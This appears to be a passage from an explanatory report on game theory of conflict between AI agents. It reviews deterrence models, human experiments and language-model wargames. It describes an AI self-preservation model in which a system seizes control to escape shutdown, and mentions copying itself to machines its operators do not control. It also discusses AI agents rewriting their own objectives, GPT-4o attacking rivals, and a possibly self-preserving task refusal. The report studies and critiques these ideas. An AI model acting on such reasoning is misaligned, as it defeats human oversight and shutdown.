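F is below 50 in every row, so peace would always be possible under complete information. Under strategic risk, peace survives with light or heavy weapons and breaks down with medium ones. Medium weapons ruin an agent that waits but do much less harm to one that attacks. With heavy weapons, every agent loses nearly everything, and attacking first makes little difference.

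Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer this as a way to reconcile the common view that nuclear weapons helped keep the superpowers from fighting each other with the equally common view that semi-automatic weapons fuel civil wars in Africa. They test neither claim. Among software agents, a tool that can delete an unprepared rival but does little to one that is already attacking would resemble the medium weapons. Giving both agents more powerful tools is therefore an unreliable way to keep them peaceful.

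Unequal strength can have the opposite effect. Under complete information, inequality can only make peace harder, because it increases the stronger side's temptation to attack. Under strategic risk it can also reduce fear on both sides. The stronger side would still win if its rival moved first, and the weaker side would gain little by moving first. When the sides differ, the condition for peace becomes

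(P − F_A)(P − F_B) > (W_A − S_A)(W_B − S_B),

provided that P also exceeds both F_A and F_B.

With equal agents and the original game's payoffs, the left-hand side is 5 × 5 = 25 and the right-hand side is 15 × 15 = 225, so peace fails. Now suppose A becomes much stronger and B much weaker. A gets 48 from a surprise attack, 46 if both attack and 45 if B attacks first, while B's corresponding payoffs are 8, 3 and 2. The left-hand side is now 2 × 42 = 84 and the right-hand side is 1 × 1 = 1, so peace survives.

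Peace survives only because B can still do some harm. If B were so weak that A could get 55 from a surprise attack, A would attack regardless of what it believed about B's intentions. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a limited military advantage may be better for peace than equality, but that the weaker side must keep enough weapons to make an attack unattractive. On the cluster, removing B's last means of retaliation might therefore be more dangerous than leaving B weak but able to retaliate.

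Defences can create a similar danger. In separate work, Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that defensive weapons limit retaliation, so a country has more reason to launch a surprise attack if it alone acquires them. A's defences reduce what B can gain by attacking, but they may also make A more willing to start a fight.

In the model, human supervisors who can intervene only after a fight has begun make peace harder to sustain under complete information, because they cut short the painful conflict that would have deterred the attacker. Under strategic risk, late intervention also protects the victim, which reduces the need to strike first. Suppose the institute's staff would restore some of the lost work in the morning, raising F from 45 to 47, W from 25 to 35 and S from 10 to 33. This makes attacking a peaceful rival slightly more tempting, but it lowers the value that peace must exceed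 from 60 to 49, so peace worth 50 now survives. Late intervention is most useful when a victim's position keeps getting worse after the first strike, and it may do harm when victims can recover and retaliate by themselves.

The model leaves out bargaining, and neither side chooses how many weapons to have. It shows how fear can lead to war even when both sides prefer peace, but not whether they could have avoided war by negotiating.

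### When aggression feeds aggression

Expecting an attack can make an agent attack out of fear, but it can also make the agent back down, as in the game of Chicken. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) works out when each happens. Two players each hold part of a territory and decide at the same time whether to challenge the other by demanding more. If only one challenges, the other can concede or fight. If both challenge, they fight. Challenging also harms the challenger, for example through sanctions or a damaged reputation, and each player knows only how large this harm would be for itself.

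In this model, an agent that challenges its rival demands the most that the rival would concede without a fight. In one version, agents A and B each hold 50 processors. Because each agent does its most useful work first, it values a processor it already has at 1 and one it takes from its rival at 0.5. A fight gives the winner all 100 processors and reduces each agent's payoff by 10. An agent that challenges alone would win a fight with probability 0.9, and if both challenge, each wins with probability 0.5.

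If B challenges and A does not, A does best to give up all 50 of its processors, because resisting would lose it 52.5 on average. If A challenges too, it loses 22.5 on average, so challenging improves its payoff by 27.5 before the cost of challenging is subtracted. If B is peaceful, A can take B's 50 processors by challenging, which is worth 25 before that cost. A therefore has more reason to challenge when B does. An agent with a challenge cost of 26 would challenge only if it thought the chance of its rival challenging was above 0.4.

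If a fight instead reduces each payoff by 20, a challenge still raises A's payoff by 25 against a peaceful rival, but by only 17.5 against an aggressive one. A is now more cautious when it expects aggression. The same happens if a fight reduces each payoff by 10 but moving first brings no advantage. A challenge then raises A's payoff by 11.25 against a peaceful rival and leaves it unchanged against an aggressive one.

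Aggression thus provokes aggression when fighting causes small losses and moving first brings a large advantage, and deters it otherwise. Conflicts between programs could well have both features, since a fight may use little computing time and a successful first move may lock the rival out. This result also depends on each side valuing what it has more than what it could take. If it valued gains more, expecting a challenge would always make it more cautious. Baliga and Sjöström add that a peaceful player in their model can always avoid a fight by conceding. If surprise attacks led straight to war, aggression might provoke aggression even when war caused very large losses.

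Making fights more destructive can at first encourage challenges. With no first-mover advantage in the example, a rival would give up 22.5 processors to avoid a fight that reduces its payoff by 10, and 32.5 to avoid one that reduces it by 20. More agents are tempted to challenge when they can gain a larger concession. Once a fight would reduce the rival's payoff by 37.5, it would concede all 50 processors, so making fights even more destructive only makes challengers more cautious. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that this may explain why there were so many provocations and proxy wars during the Cold War. By contrast, increasing A's ability to punish B alone always makes attacking less attractive to B.

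A rising power's growth can also make conflict either more or less likely. As the rising power gets stronger, it challenges more often and the established power challenges less often. If the two were initially equally likely to challenge, a small increase in the rising power's strength makes conflict more likely. Once the rising power is strong enough, further growth makes conflict less likely because the established power concedes. This version of the model leaves out the fear of future demands that drives a preventive attack, so it explains how growth affects leverage but explains little about attacks meant to remove a rival.

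Baliga and Sjöström also consider investments that reduce A's losses from a conflict. If those losses are already small enough for A to resist B's largest demands, such an investment reduces what A would concede, so B has less reason to challenge. If A would still concede everything, the investment makes A more aggressive. This discourages B if B becomes more cautious when it expects aggression. But if B becomes more aggressive, A may do better to invest less.

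A surviving rival can also try to recover what it has lost. In a two-period version of the model, players who care equally about both periods do not challenge in the first, because a gain then would make the loser more aggressive in the second. Players who ignore the future each challenge with probability 0.2 in the first period, which gives a 4 per cent chance of conflict. An attacker that permanently removes its rival would not face retaliation from it.

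### Experiments with people

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's account of fear assumes that each side reasons perfectly about the other, but experiments suggest that people attack out of fear even when, by ordinary game theory, they have nothing to fear. In Abbink and de Haan's *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (2014), pairs of players earned money over many rounds, and in any round one player could deactivate the other. The victim lost all its earnings, would earn much less in future and could no longer strike. The attacker gained only safety. Players showed no sign of striking out of pure nastiness, but they strongly feared it in others, and as many as 80 per cent struck out of fear. Mutual trust could considerably reduce hostility.

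Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added weapons to this game. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, both players earned money from a lottery and could spend 1 Australian dollar (A$1) on a weapon, called a "token". In any round, a player could spend A$1.50 to strike. If the striker had more tokens, only the opponent lost their accumulated earnings and 90 per cent of their future lottery income. If the two had equal numbers, both suffered this loss, and a striker with fewer tokens harmed only themselves. Strikers took nothing from their victims, so two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never buy tokens or strike.

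The researchers compared four versions of the game:

| Version | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Both players start with no tokens and see each other's numbers | 13 of 29 |
| The same, but each player's number is hidden from the other | 3 of 29 |
| One player starts half a token ahead, numbers visible | 21 of 30 |
| The same, but the players can earn more by bargaining | 7 of 26 |

When players started equal and could see each other's tokens, one got ahead in 17 pairs. The leading player struck in 13 of these, usually as soon as it had the advantage. When token counts were hidden, one player got ahead in 16 pairs, but the leading player never struck. The three strikes in that version all hit both players, and one of the strikers later called its strike a mistake.

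Uncertainty favoured peace in the experiment with hidden tokens but encourages attack in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, because the two kinds of uncertainty differ. In the model, each side doubts whether the other will stay peaceful, which gives it a reason to attack first. In the experiment, a player did not know whether its strike would destroy the other player alone or both of them. Hidden strength therefore deterred attacks, even though players could not show their opponents that they were armed.

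Inequality raised the share of pairs with a strike from 45 to 70 per cent, a difference on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05). This is another apparent contradiction, but the game did not meet both conditions under which Chassang and Padró i Miquel expect peace: that the stronger side is far ahead and that the weaker side can still do harm. The initial advantage was small enough for the weaker player to overtake it by buying a single token, and until then the weaker player could not retaliate.

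The peaceful pairs are limited evidence that a safe lead matters. Of the nine unequal pairs with no strike, seven kept a gap of at least one and a half tokens, while 15 of the 21 strikes in that version came when the players were half a token apart. These figures do not prove that a large gap caused peace, because the players chose how many tokens to buy, and those inclined to strike often did so before a gap could open.

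Bargaining gave both players something to lose, because a strike ended their opportunities to bargain. In every round, if they agreed on the shares within a minute, they could divide A$7 in place of their lottery winnings, which never exceeded A$3.40 each. With bargaining, the share of pairs with a strike fell from 70 to 27 per cent. Nearly nine in ten bargaining outcomes were even splits, so players with more tokens made little use of them to get a larger share.

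In another experiment, *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) gave one player a rising chance of winning a fight. Preventive wars were less common when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising player could commit in advance. Communication and repeated meetings also made them less likely. These results fit the theory that preventive attacks come from a commitment problem, and add to Tingley's evidence that people respond to this problem, though imperfectly.

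The experiments show how easily fear can lead people to attack for no material gain, but they cannot establish how often AI agents would do the same. The stakes were small sums of money, which are a poor substitute for survival, and people bring suspicions and ideas of fairness that an AI agent may not share.

### Rivals that nobody has noticed

These models and experiments all assume that each side knows who its rivals are. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, drops that assumption. An agent that has found another nearby can attack it, collaborate with it or do neither, but can never be sure that it has found every other agent. Dam starts from the "Dark Forest" argument, made famous by Liu Cixin's novel of that name, that a civilization should attack any other it detects. AI agents on an open network could face the same uncertainty about who else is present, but the list of running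 programs would make it much less serious on the institute's cluster.

In Dam's model, an agent wants to survive for as long as possible. Suppose agent A has found agent B and knows that B will attack it in every period after the first. In each period, something other than B destroys A with probability 0.1. An attack by B destroys A with probability 0.99, and a strike by A destroys B with probability 0.9. Over three periods, A can expect to exist at the start of 2.63 periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. If no other agent is involved, striking is better by 0.72 periods.

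But an unnoticed third agent, C, might destroy B in the first period anyway, then help A if A has held back and attack A if it has struck. In that case, holding back would be better by almost 0.9. If w is the probability that A gives to this possibility, striking is better on average only when

0.72 × (1 − w) > 0.9 × w,

which holds when w is below about 0.445. Dam proves a more general result. If A puts the chance that any unnoticed agent will act at 0.445 or less, striking is better whatever A believes about what such an agent would do. Above that figure, some beliefs still favour striking and others favour restraint.

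The threshold falls as A looks further ahead, because a hidden agent has more time to help or harm A. The threshold is 0.398 if A considers six periods after the first, and 0.039 if A considers 200. If an agent plans for a long future, the case for striking may therefore hold under every belief only when that agent is nearly certain that no hidden agent will act.

This does not favor restraint, because Dam shows that the threshold is below one half for every choice, including collaboration and doing nothing. C might, for example, punish A for holding back, or attack A only if no other attacker had done so first. In one of Dam's examples, striking B reveals A to a weak attacker. A stronger attacker then thinks A is less likely to survive long enough to be worth attacking, and uses its one attack elsewhere. As a result, A expects to last 4.87 of seven periods if it strikes and only 1.97 if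 it does nothing.

The thresholds are low because they allow for the least favourable belief consistent with A's observations, which A may have good reason to reject. In the three-period example, if hidden agents neither help A nor react to its choice, striking is at least as good as doing nothing, however likely those agents are to act. A's knowledge of how outsiders respond to an attack can therefore matter more than the number of outsiders.

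## How the objective an agent is given changes conflict

In most of the examples so far, each agent's objective has been to get as much of its own work done as possible, and it has given no weight to its rival's results. Giving an agent a different objective can change the outcome even if the cluster, the odds and the losses from fighting stay the same. The objective determines what an agent gains by attacking, what it can lose to retaliation and which settlements it will accept.

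### Doing better than a rival

Designers sometimes reward an agent for outperforming another, as in a contest with a ranking. The agent's objective is then its own payoff minus α times its rival's. If α is 0, only its own payoff counts, and if α is 1, only the difference between the two payoffs counts.

Suppose agents A and B can fight over 100 processors. A wins with probability p, and fighting reduces A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B. A settlement gives x processors to A and the rest to B.

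- Settling is worth x − α(100 − x) to A.
- Fighting is worth (100p − c_A) − α(100(1 − p) − c_B) to A.
- A therefore prefers to settle if x > 100p − (c_A − αc_B)/(1 + α).
- By the same reasoning, B prefers to settle if x < 100p + (c_B − αc_A)/(1 + α).

Subtracting the lower limit from the upper gives the width of the bargaining range:

(1 − α)(c_A + c_B)/(1 + α).

The range shrinks for two reasons. Each agent counts its rival's losses in a fight as a partial gain, which makes fighting less bad for it. Each processor it concedes also counts against it twice, as its own loss and as its rival's gain. With even odds and costs of 20 each, A and B can settle on anything from 30 to 70 processors for A when α is 0, a width of 40. When α is 0.5, the range runs from 43.3 to 56.7, a width of 13.3. When α is 1, only an even split remains, and it is no better for either agent than fighting.

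When the range of divisions that both agents would accept is narrow, a small error in estimating their chances of winning can lead to a fight. If each agent thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning, each will settle for 40 processors when α is 0, and there are enough for both. When α is 0.5, each insists on at least 53.3, and they fight because there aren't enough for both.

Valuing relative success can also make an agent's threats credible. Suppose that retaliation would use up 10 processors' worth of A's work and destroy 40 processors' worth of B's. An agent that values only its own work would not retaliate. If A also gives B's losses a weight of α, retaliation is worth −10 + 40α to A, so its threat is credible when α is above 0.25. But an unprovoked attack with the same effects is worth just as much to A, so B cannot trust A to leave it alone in return for a concession.

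Adding other agents can restore some room for agreement. Suppose A and B each compare themselves with the average of their rival and a third agent, C, which takes no part in the dispute. Each then gives its rival's losses half as much weight, so α/2 replaces α in the formula. Even at α = 1, the range is 13.3, because a fight would leave both A and B worse off relative to C.

### All-or-nothing tasks

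Agents whose half-finished jobs are worthless cannot usefully split the processors, but they can hold a lottery for all of them. In the earlier example, where fighting was worth 65 to A and 15 to B, both agents prefer a lottery to fighting if it gives A between a 65 and an 85 per cent chance of winning, which is the earlier bargaining range expressed as probabilities. Coding agents in an experiment described later agreed on tournaments, which resemble lotteries in which skill affects the odds.

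The agents can also use a side payment to compensate the one that gives way. If B's results would still be worth 40 after a day's delay, A could run its job tonight and leave the cluster to B tomorrow. A would get 100 and B would get 40, which is better for both than fighting.

This arrangement can be easier to enforce than a lottery. A will have finished the archive by tomorrow, so it will have no use for the processors it promised to B and no reason to break the promise. If its objective were to transcribe as many recordings as it could find, it would still have a use for the processors. An open-ended objective can therefore create a commitment problem that a limited task avoids.

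The compensation must help the other agent achieve its objective. If B's results will be worthless after tonight, processors tomorrow are no use to it. The two agents may then have nothing to trade, unless A controls something else that B needs. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly suggests that side payments between AI developers would be easier if institutions let them negotiate several issues together.

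### When the future ends

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each agent gets 50 a night if both stay peaceful, 25 if both attack, and 60 for attacking a peaceful rival. Only the prospect of later nights can restrain them. Suppose each stays peaceful until the other attacks, and from then on attacks every night. If each night is followed by another with probability d, an agent expects a total of 50/(1 − d) from staying peaceful and 60 + 25d/(1 − d) from attacking at once. Staying peaceful gives the higher total when d is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

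If both agents know that the cluster will close after exactly five nights, this restraint breaks down. On the fifth night they have no later nights to protect, so both attack. Each can foresee this on the fourth night, and holding back would not prevent it, so both attack then too. The same reasoning applies to the third, second and first nights.

The unravelling requires each agent to be confident that the other will follow the whole chain of reasoning, and an attack to be worthwhile on the last night. In the original version of the game, a surprise attack brought only 45, so peace is an equilibrium on the fifth night and can hold on the others. The next section covers how a known last period affected how often language models went to war with each other.

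An agent's objective can create a last period for that agent. If A's only goal is to finish a task by morning, nothing that happens to A afterwards affects that goal, even if the cluster runs for years. Retaliation that would take effect after the deadline therefore does not deter A, so D is zero in the attacker's calculation.

Denial still works on such an agent, since a failed attack would waste resources it needs for the task. The institute's staff can also check the logs for attacks before accepting A's transcripts, so that A would risk failing at the one thing it values if it attacked.

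A short horizon can also prevent some attacks. In the earlier example of two agents that had to guard against each other, both did better by fighting if they would share the cluster for five nights, but not for three. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that short-sighted AI systems might avoid some bargaining failures, but would still need to see far enough ahead to recognise that a conflict could be catastrophic.

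### Patience and the risk of shutdown

A patient agent loses more by being shut down, so it may give up more to prevent shutdown. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI system that receives a reward r at every step while it runs. At each step, people shut it down permanently with probability p. The system values a reward t steps away at γᵗ times its amount, so a γ close to 1 makes it patient. It can accept the risk of shutdown, or it can take a loss of C to seize control, which ends the risk permanently.

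- Accepting the risk is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).
- Seizing control at once is worth −C + γr/(1 − γ), since the system misses one reward while it acts.

With r = 1, seizing control is better if C is below

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

For a system with γ = 0.99 that faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step, C* is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the system would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to escape the risk. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, C* is only 3.74. With γ = 0.5 and a 50 per cent risk, C* is negative, so the system would not seize control even if C were zero.

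Saklakov concludes that a misaligned system, one whose objective does not penalise harming or disempowering people, will almost always have an incentive to seize control. The argument relies on a 2021 theorem by Alex Turner and colleagues, which shows that in many environments avoiding shutdown is the best policy for most reward functions. But the model's own figures do not support so broad a conclusion. With γ = 0.9, a 10 per cent risk of shutdown and C = 5, the system does better by accepting the risk than by acting to prevent shutdown, even if it is better off running than shut down.

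The model also assumes that every attempt to seize control succeeds. If an attempt instead succeeds with probability s, and failure leads to permanent shutdown, then an attempt in the case with γ = 0.99 is worth 99s − C. Even if C is zero, the attempt is worthwhile only when s is above 0.51. Security measures that make success unlikely can therefore deter a system that has a strong incentive to avoid shutdown.

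In this model, the risk of shutdown gives the system no reason to behave well, because until it seizes control the risk is the same however it behaves. Reducing the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per step lowers C* from 48.75 to about 8. Shutting the system down only for misconduct would lower C* further, since good behaviour would then protect it.

A limited task has a similar effect. Suppose a system values each of the next ten steps equally and nothing after them. With a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, it can expect 9.6 from accepting the risk and at most 9 from seizing control. If the task takes 100 steps, it can expect 63.4 from accepting the risk and 99 − C from seizing control, so it may have a reason to seize control.

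Saklakov also considers how people would respond. If seizing control is at least as good for the system as accepting the risk, people who know this will try to shut it down first, and no stable peace is possible. If seizing control is worse, peace can be an equilibrium. People may still attack a harmless system if they cannot tell it is harmless, and Saklakov warns that checking a complex system's incentives may require more computation than is practical.

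### What a penalty for harm can do

In Saklakov's model, an aligned system's objective heavily penalises harming people or taking control from them. Saklakov proves that such a system never seizes control, but the proof assumes a penalty larger than any possible gain. A finite penalty must grow with the system's patience (γ). A penalty of 100 is more than enough when γ is 0.99 and the risk is 1 per cent, but when γ is 0.999, the minimum penalty (C*) rises to about 908.

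The penalty must also cover actions that cause no physical harm. For example, a system could copy itself to a machine that its operators do not control, which might end the risk of shutdown.

A penalty for harming people does not prevent attacks on other AI agents either. Saklakov acknowledges that two aligned systems might fight if their goals differ slightly or they compete for the same resources. The Center on Long-Term Risk likewise argues that aligning each system with its developer would not be enough to prevent conflict. It points out that both governments in the Cuban Missile Crisis would have considered total nuclear war a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to fighting one.

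Designers could extend the penalty to cover harm to other agents, but this might make an agent easier to attack. In the earlier reputation example, retaliation brought A a net gain of 6 processors. If A's objective deducted 10 for harming B, retaliating would leave A worse off by 4, so B could attack without risking retaliation. Similarly, the Center on Long-Term Risk argues that an agent that accepts every proposed agreement would avoid bargaining failures, but others could exploit it, so developers would probably not want to build it.

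Penalizing an agent only for unprovoked harm would preserve its threat to retaliate. The penalty would work only as well as the agent could identify its attacker, which is again the problem of attribution.

### Choosing an aggressive agent

A principal, the person or organisation an agent acts for, may gain by giving the agent a more aggressive objective than the principal's own. Suppose two laboratories own agents A and B, and each laboratory cares only about how many processors it gets. Each chooses whether its agent will value only the agent's own payoff (α = 0) or relative success as well (α = 0.5). If each side has an even chance of winning and loses the equivalent of 20 processors by fighting, a fight is worth 30 processors to each laboratory.

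If only A's owner chooses relative success, the agents will accept any settlement that gives A between 43.3 and 70 processors. Under Nash's rule A gets 56.7. If both owners choose it, the split returns to 50 to 50, but the bargaining range is only a third as wide as when neither did. Suppose, then, that bargaining breaks down 10 per cent of the time with one aggressive agent and 20 per cent of the time with two. The laboratories can expect the following numbers of processors, with A's owner first:

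| | B values its own payoff | B values relative success |
|---|---|---|
| **A values its own payoff** | 50, 50 | 42, 54 |
| **A values relative success** | 54, 42 | 46, 46 |

Each laboratory does better with an aggressive agent whatever the other chooses, but if both choose one, each ends up with 46 processors instead of the 50 it could have had.

Schelling noted in his 1956 work on bargaining that negotiators can commit themselves by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change or who has incentives of its own. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), the economists Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd studied company owners who choose how to pay their managers. When firms compete by deciding how much to produce, an owner gains by rewarding sales as well as profit, because a manager eager to expand makes the rival cut back. If every owner does this, output rises and they all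 earn less.

Giving an AI agent an aggressive objective helps its principal if the rival gives way, but a milder objective may be better if the rival responds aggressively, as it can in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Similarly, when firms compete on price, an owner does better with a manager who is reluctant to cut prices, because the rival then has less reason to cut its own.

An AI system that can rewrite its own objective could do the same for itself. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) builds on AI researcher Steve Omohundro's suggestion that a system might add a term that values revenge. In the earlier example of an empty threat, retaliating would have used 10 processors' worth of A's work. If A adds a term that values revenge at 15, it will retaliate. If B knows this and holds back, A never has to retaliate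 and does better even by its original objective.

This works only if B can see the change and expects it to last. If staff could edit A's instructions after an attack, B might expect them to delete the revenge term before A wasted more processors. Miller and colleagues point out that the ability to change objectives also weakens reputation. A system that could win back trust by altering its objective has less to lose by breaking a promise. They also suggest that fierce competition might push systems towards almost identical objectives, each suited to influencing the others. They support this with a fictional story and theoretical argument, so it remains a conjecture.

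### Surrogate goals

A rival can threaten an agent whose objective includes people's welfare by threatening to harm people. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) points out that if an AI system has learned what people want, another system might try to extort resources from it by threatening to kill people. Baumann proposes giving the first system a surrogate goal, an extra goal that its owner doesn't care about, in the hope that others will threaten that goal instead.

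*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes business decisions for him. A competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as it does about the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent is just as likely to give way. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

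As an invented example, suppose the market is worth $300 to Bob, the advertisements would cause him $500 in damage, and his agent gives in 70 per cent of the time. If Alice always carries out her threat when the agent refuses, Bob's average loss is 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 500 = $360. With the surrogate goal, it is 0.7 × 300 = $210. Alice's chance of success and average spending stay the same, so she has no reason to resist the change. But if Bob's agent refused every threat, Alice would lose her chance of a concession and might punish him for it.

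The two threats must be about equally attractive to Alice. If burning money were harder for her than buying advertisements, she would threaten the advertisements as before. If it were much easier, she would make more threats. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann calls private information a major obstacle, since the two sides will seldom know exactly how attractive each threat is. The surrogate goal must also not affect the agent's other decisions. Baumann's example is the goal of preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across from existing, which hardly ever matters unless someone threatens to make one.

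The main objection is that the agent has a reason to drop the surrogate goal, because having it attracts threats. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, argued that it fails for this reason. An agent that cares about burned money would be safer if it stopped caring or replaced that concern with another surrogate. Alice may foresee this and go back to threatening what Bob values. Baumann replies that the agent could also value keeping its objective unchanged, though how to build this in is unclear. The developer could instead set the surrogate goal from the start and prevent the agent from altering it, but Alice would still need to verify that the developer had done so.

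If Alice does not believe that Bob's agent has the surrogate goal, Bob is no worse off than without it, provided that his agent responds to ordinary threats as before. But a surrogate goal does not stop extortion, because Bob's agent still gives in to threats as often and Alice still profits.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, the type of commitment described earlier that leaves both sides at least as well off however they would have bargained. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two countries whose representatives may both demand an oil-rich desert and go to war over it. Suppose the countries could have their representatives bargain exactly as before, but with a less destructive clash if both insisted. Each country would then know that it would be no worse off, even if it couldn't predict the outcome.

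Some of these commitments may not require the other side to inspect a program. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that others can check by watching what happens. One is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. If an agent promises never to delete a rival's backups, the rival can check a reliable log to see whether the agent has kept the promise.

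### Testing a surrogate goal in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a threat to burn money as seriously as an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios, mostly with GPT-4's help, each with both kinds of threat at the same cost to the threatener. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant, or to burn its own money, unless the owner buys an advertisement. The researchers sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario and compared how often it gave in.

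The researchers first had to change how the models behaved without a surrogate goal. Some models seemed inclined never to give way, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models were often as likely to give way to pointless threats as to real ones, so the researchers added instructions to discourage this. A model that gives way to pointless threats would be an easy target for a leverage attack, since the attacker would not need to be able to do any harm.

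Two methods worked much better than just telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal. The first was further training (fine-tuning) on examples in which the model responded to surrogate and ordinary threats in the same way. The second used three separate requests, in which the model identified whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original. Separating the requests matters because a model may be less likely to give in if its input shows that the threat is harmless.

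The two methods matched the models' usual responses about equally well, but the three-step method had fewer side effects. The researchers checked for these using standard ability tests and 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning when nobody had made a threat. They did the fine-tuning in April 2024 on GPT-3.5, now an old model. The experiment tested only the agent's response, not whether a real opponent would believe in the surrogate goal and change its threat, which the main objection disputes.

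### How wording changes behaviour

Language models are usually given their objectives in words, so small changes to a prompt could affect how they treat a rival. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language models in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a classic computer model of agents that compete for food on a grid. Each agent used energy at every step and died when it ran out. It could move, share energy, or attack another agent, killing it and taking its energy. The prompt described these rules but set no goal.

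In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other source. OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt, the rate fell to 16.7 per cent. They do not state the number of trials, but the percentages and the variation they report fit six trials for each prompt, which would mean a drop from five attacks to one. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. The model was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, now almost two years old.

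The other models showed no consistent effect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with either prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half with the original prompt and in none with the added sentence. GPT-4.1, two smaller OpenAI models and two Claude models from Anthropic never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3 per cent of trials with the original prompt and in all of them with the added sentence. Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models were more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are exceptions.

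Masumori and Ikegami take the results as evidence of a survival instinct learned from human writing. They suggest that GPT-4o attacked less when told it was playing a game because its attacks had reflected a real drive to survive. But a model could also be continuing the kind of story the prompt suggests. The prompt mentioned dying and killing, and asked the agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings". The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, though under either one, an agent's behaviour would depend on details its designer may not have considered.

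The same researchers also explicitly told agents to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. GPT-4o always complied when the route was safe. When the route crossed a poison zone and the prompt warned that stepping on it would soon be fatal, GPT-4o complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. GPT-4o's refusals may reflect self-preservation, or it may have concluded that it would die before completing the task. Even the agents that always complied got only about half as far north as on the safe route.

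Developers can also use instructions to reduce aggression. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) adapted an existing wargame in which eight simulated nations choose from 27 types of action over 14 days. Each action has an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. One small model, Mistral-7B, played every nation, and the researchers ran the game ten times with each version of the prompt.

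| Addition to the prompt | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.37 |
| Write privately about balancing objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 |
| Write privately about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 |

A short summary of research on escalation reduced the average score by only 8 per cent, so asking the model to apply such ideas to its own decision was much more effective than just supplying them. With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions disappeared, although the average score still reached 6.5 by the last day, compared with 11.1 without it. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, from 1 to 0.01 also reduced the average score, to 3.33, with no change in wording.

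Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment is too narrow to support this, since it used one small model and did not measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. A nation might have escalated less by giving up something it was supposed to protect. Every nation also received the same instruction, so the experiment did not test how a restrained agent would fare against a rival whose instructions made it more aggressive.

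## How language models behave in simulated crises

In Elbaum and Panter's wargame, one small model played all eight nations. Other researchers have set larger models from different companies against each other in crises where each side can threaten, attack or hold back. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites two earlier studies, both from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The newer experiments run for more rounds and record more of the models' stated reasoning. Their results depend heavily on what the rules reward.

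### A nuclear crisis decided by territory

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Payne based the states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and better technology. State Beta had 347 warheads, but 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16.

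Each turn, both models simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Each action had a number, but the models were shown only verbal descriptions. Returning to pre-crisis positions was 0, all-out conventional war 100, a nuclear warning 125, a limited nuclear strike 450, and an attack on the enemy's capital and cities 1,000. Eight kinds of concession had negative numbers. Before acting, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move and announced what it would do, though it was free to do something else. The rival saw the announcement only after both had acted. Any action at 125 or above had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that pushed it one to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident was informed of it.

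The side that chose the higher-numbered action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two action numbers. A side won immediately if it took a 5-point lead in territory. If neither side did, the one ahead on the last turn won. Nine games could run for 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

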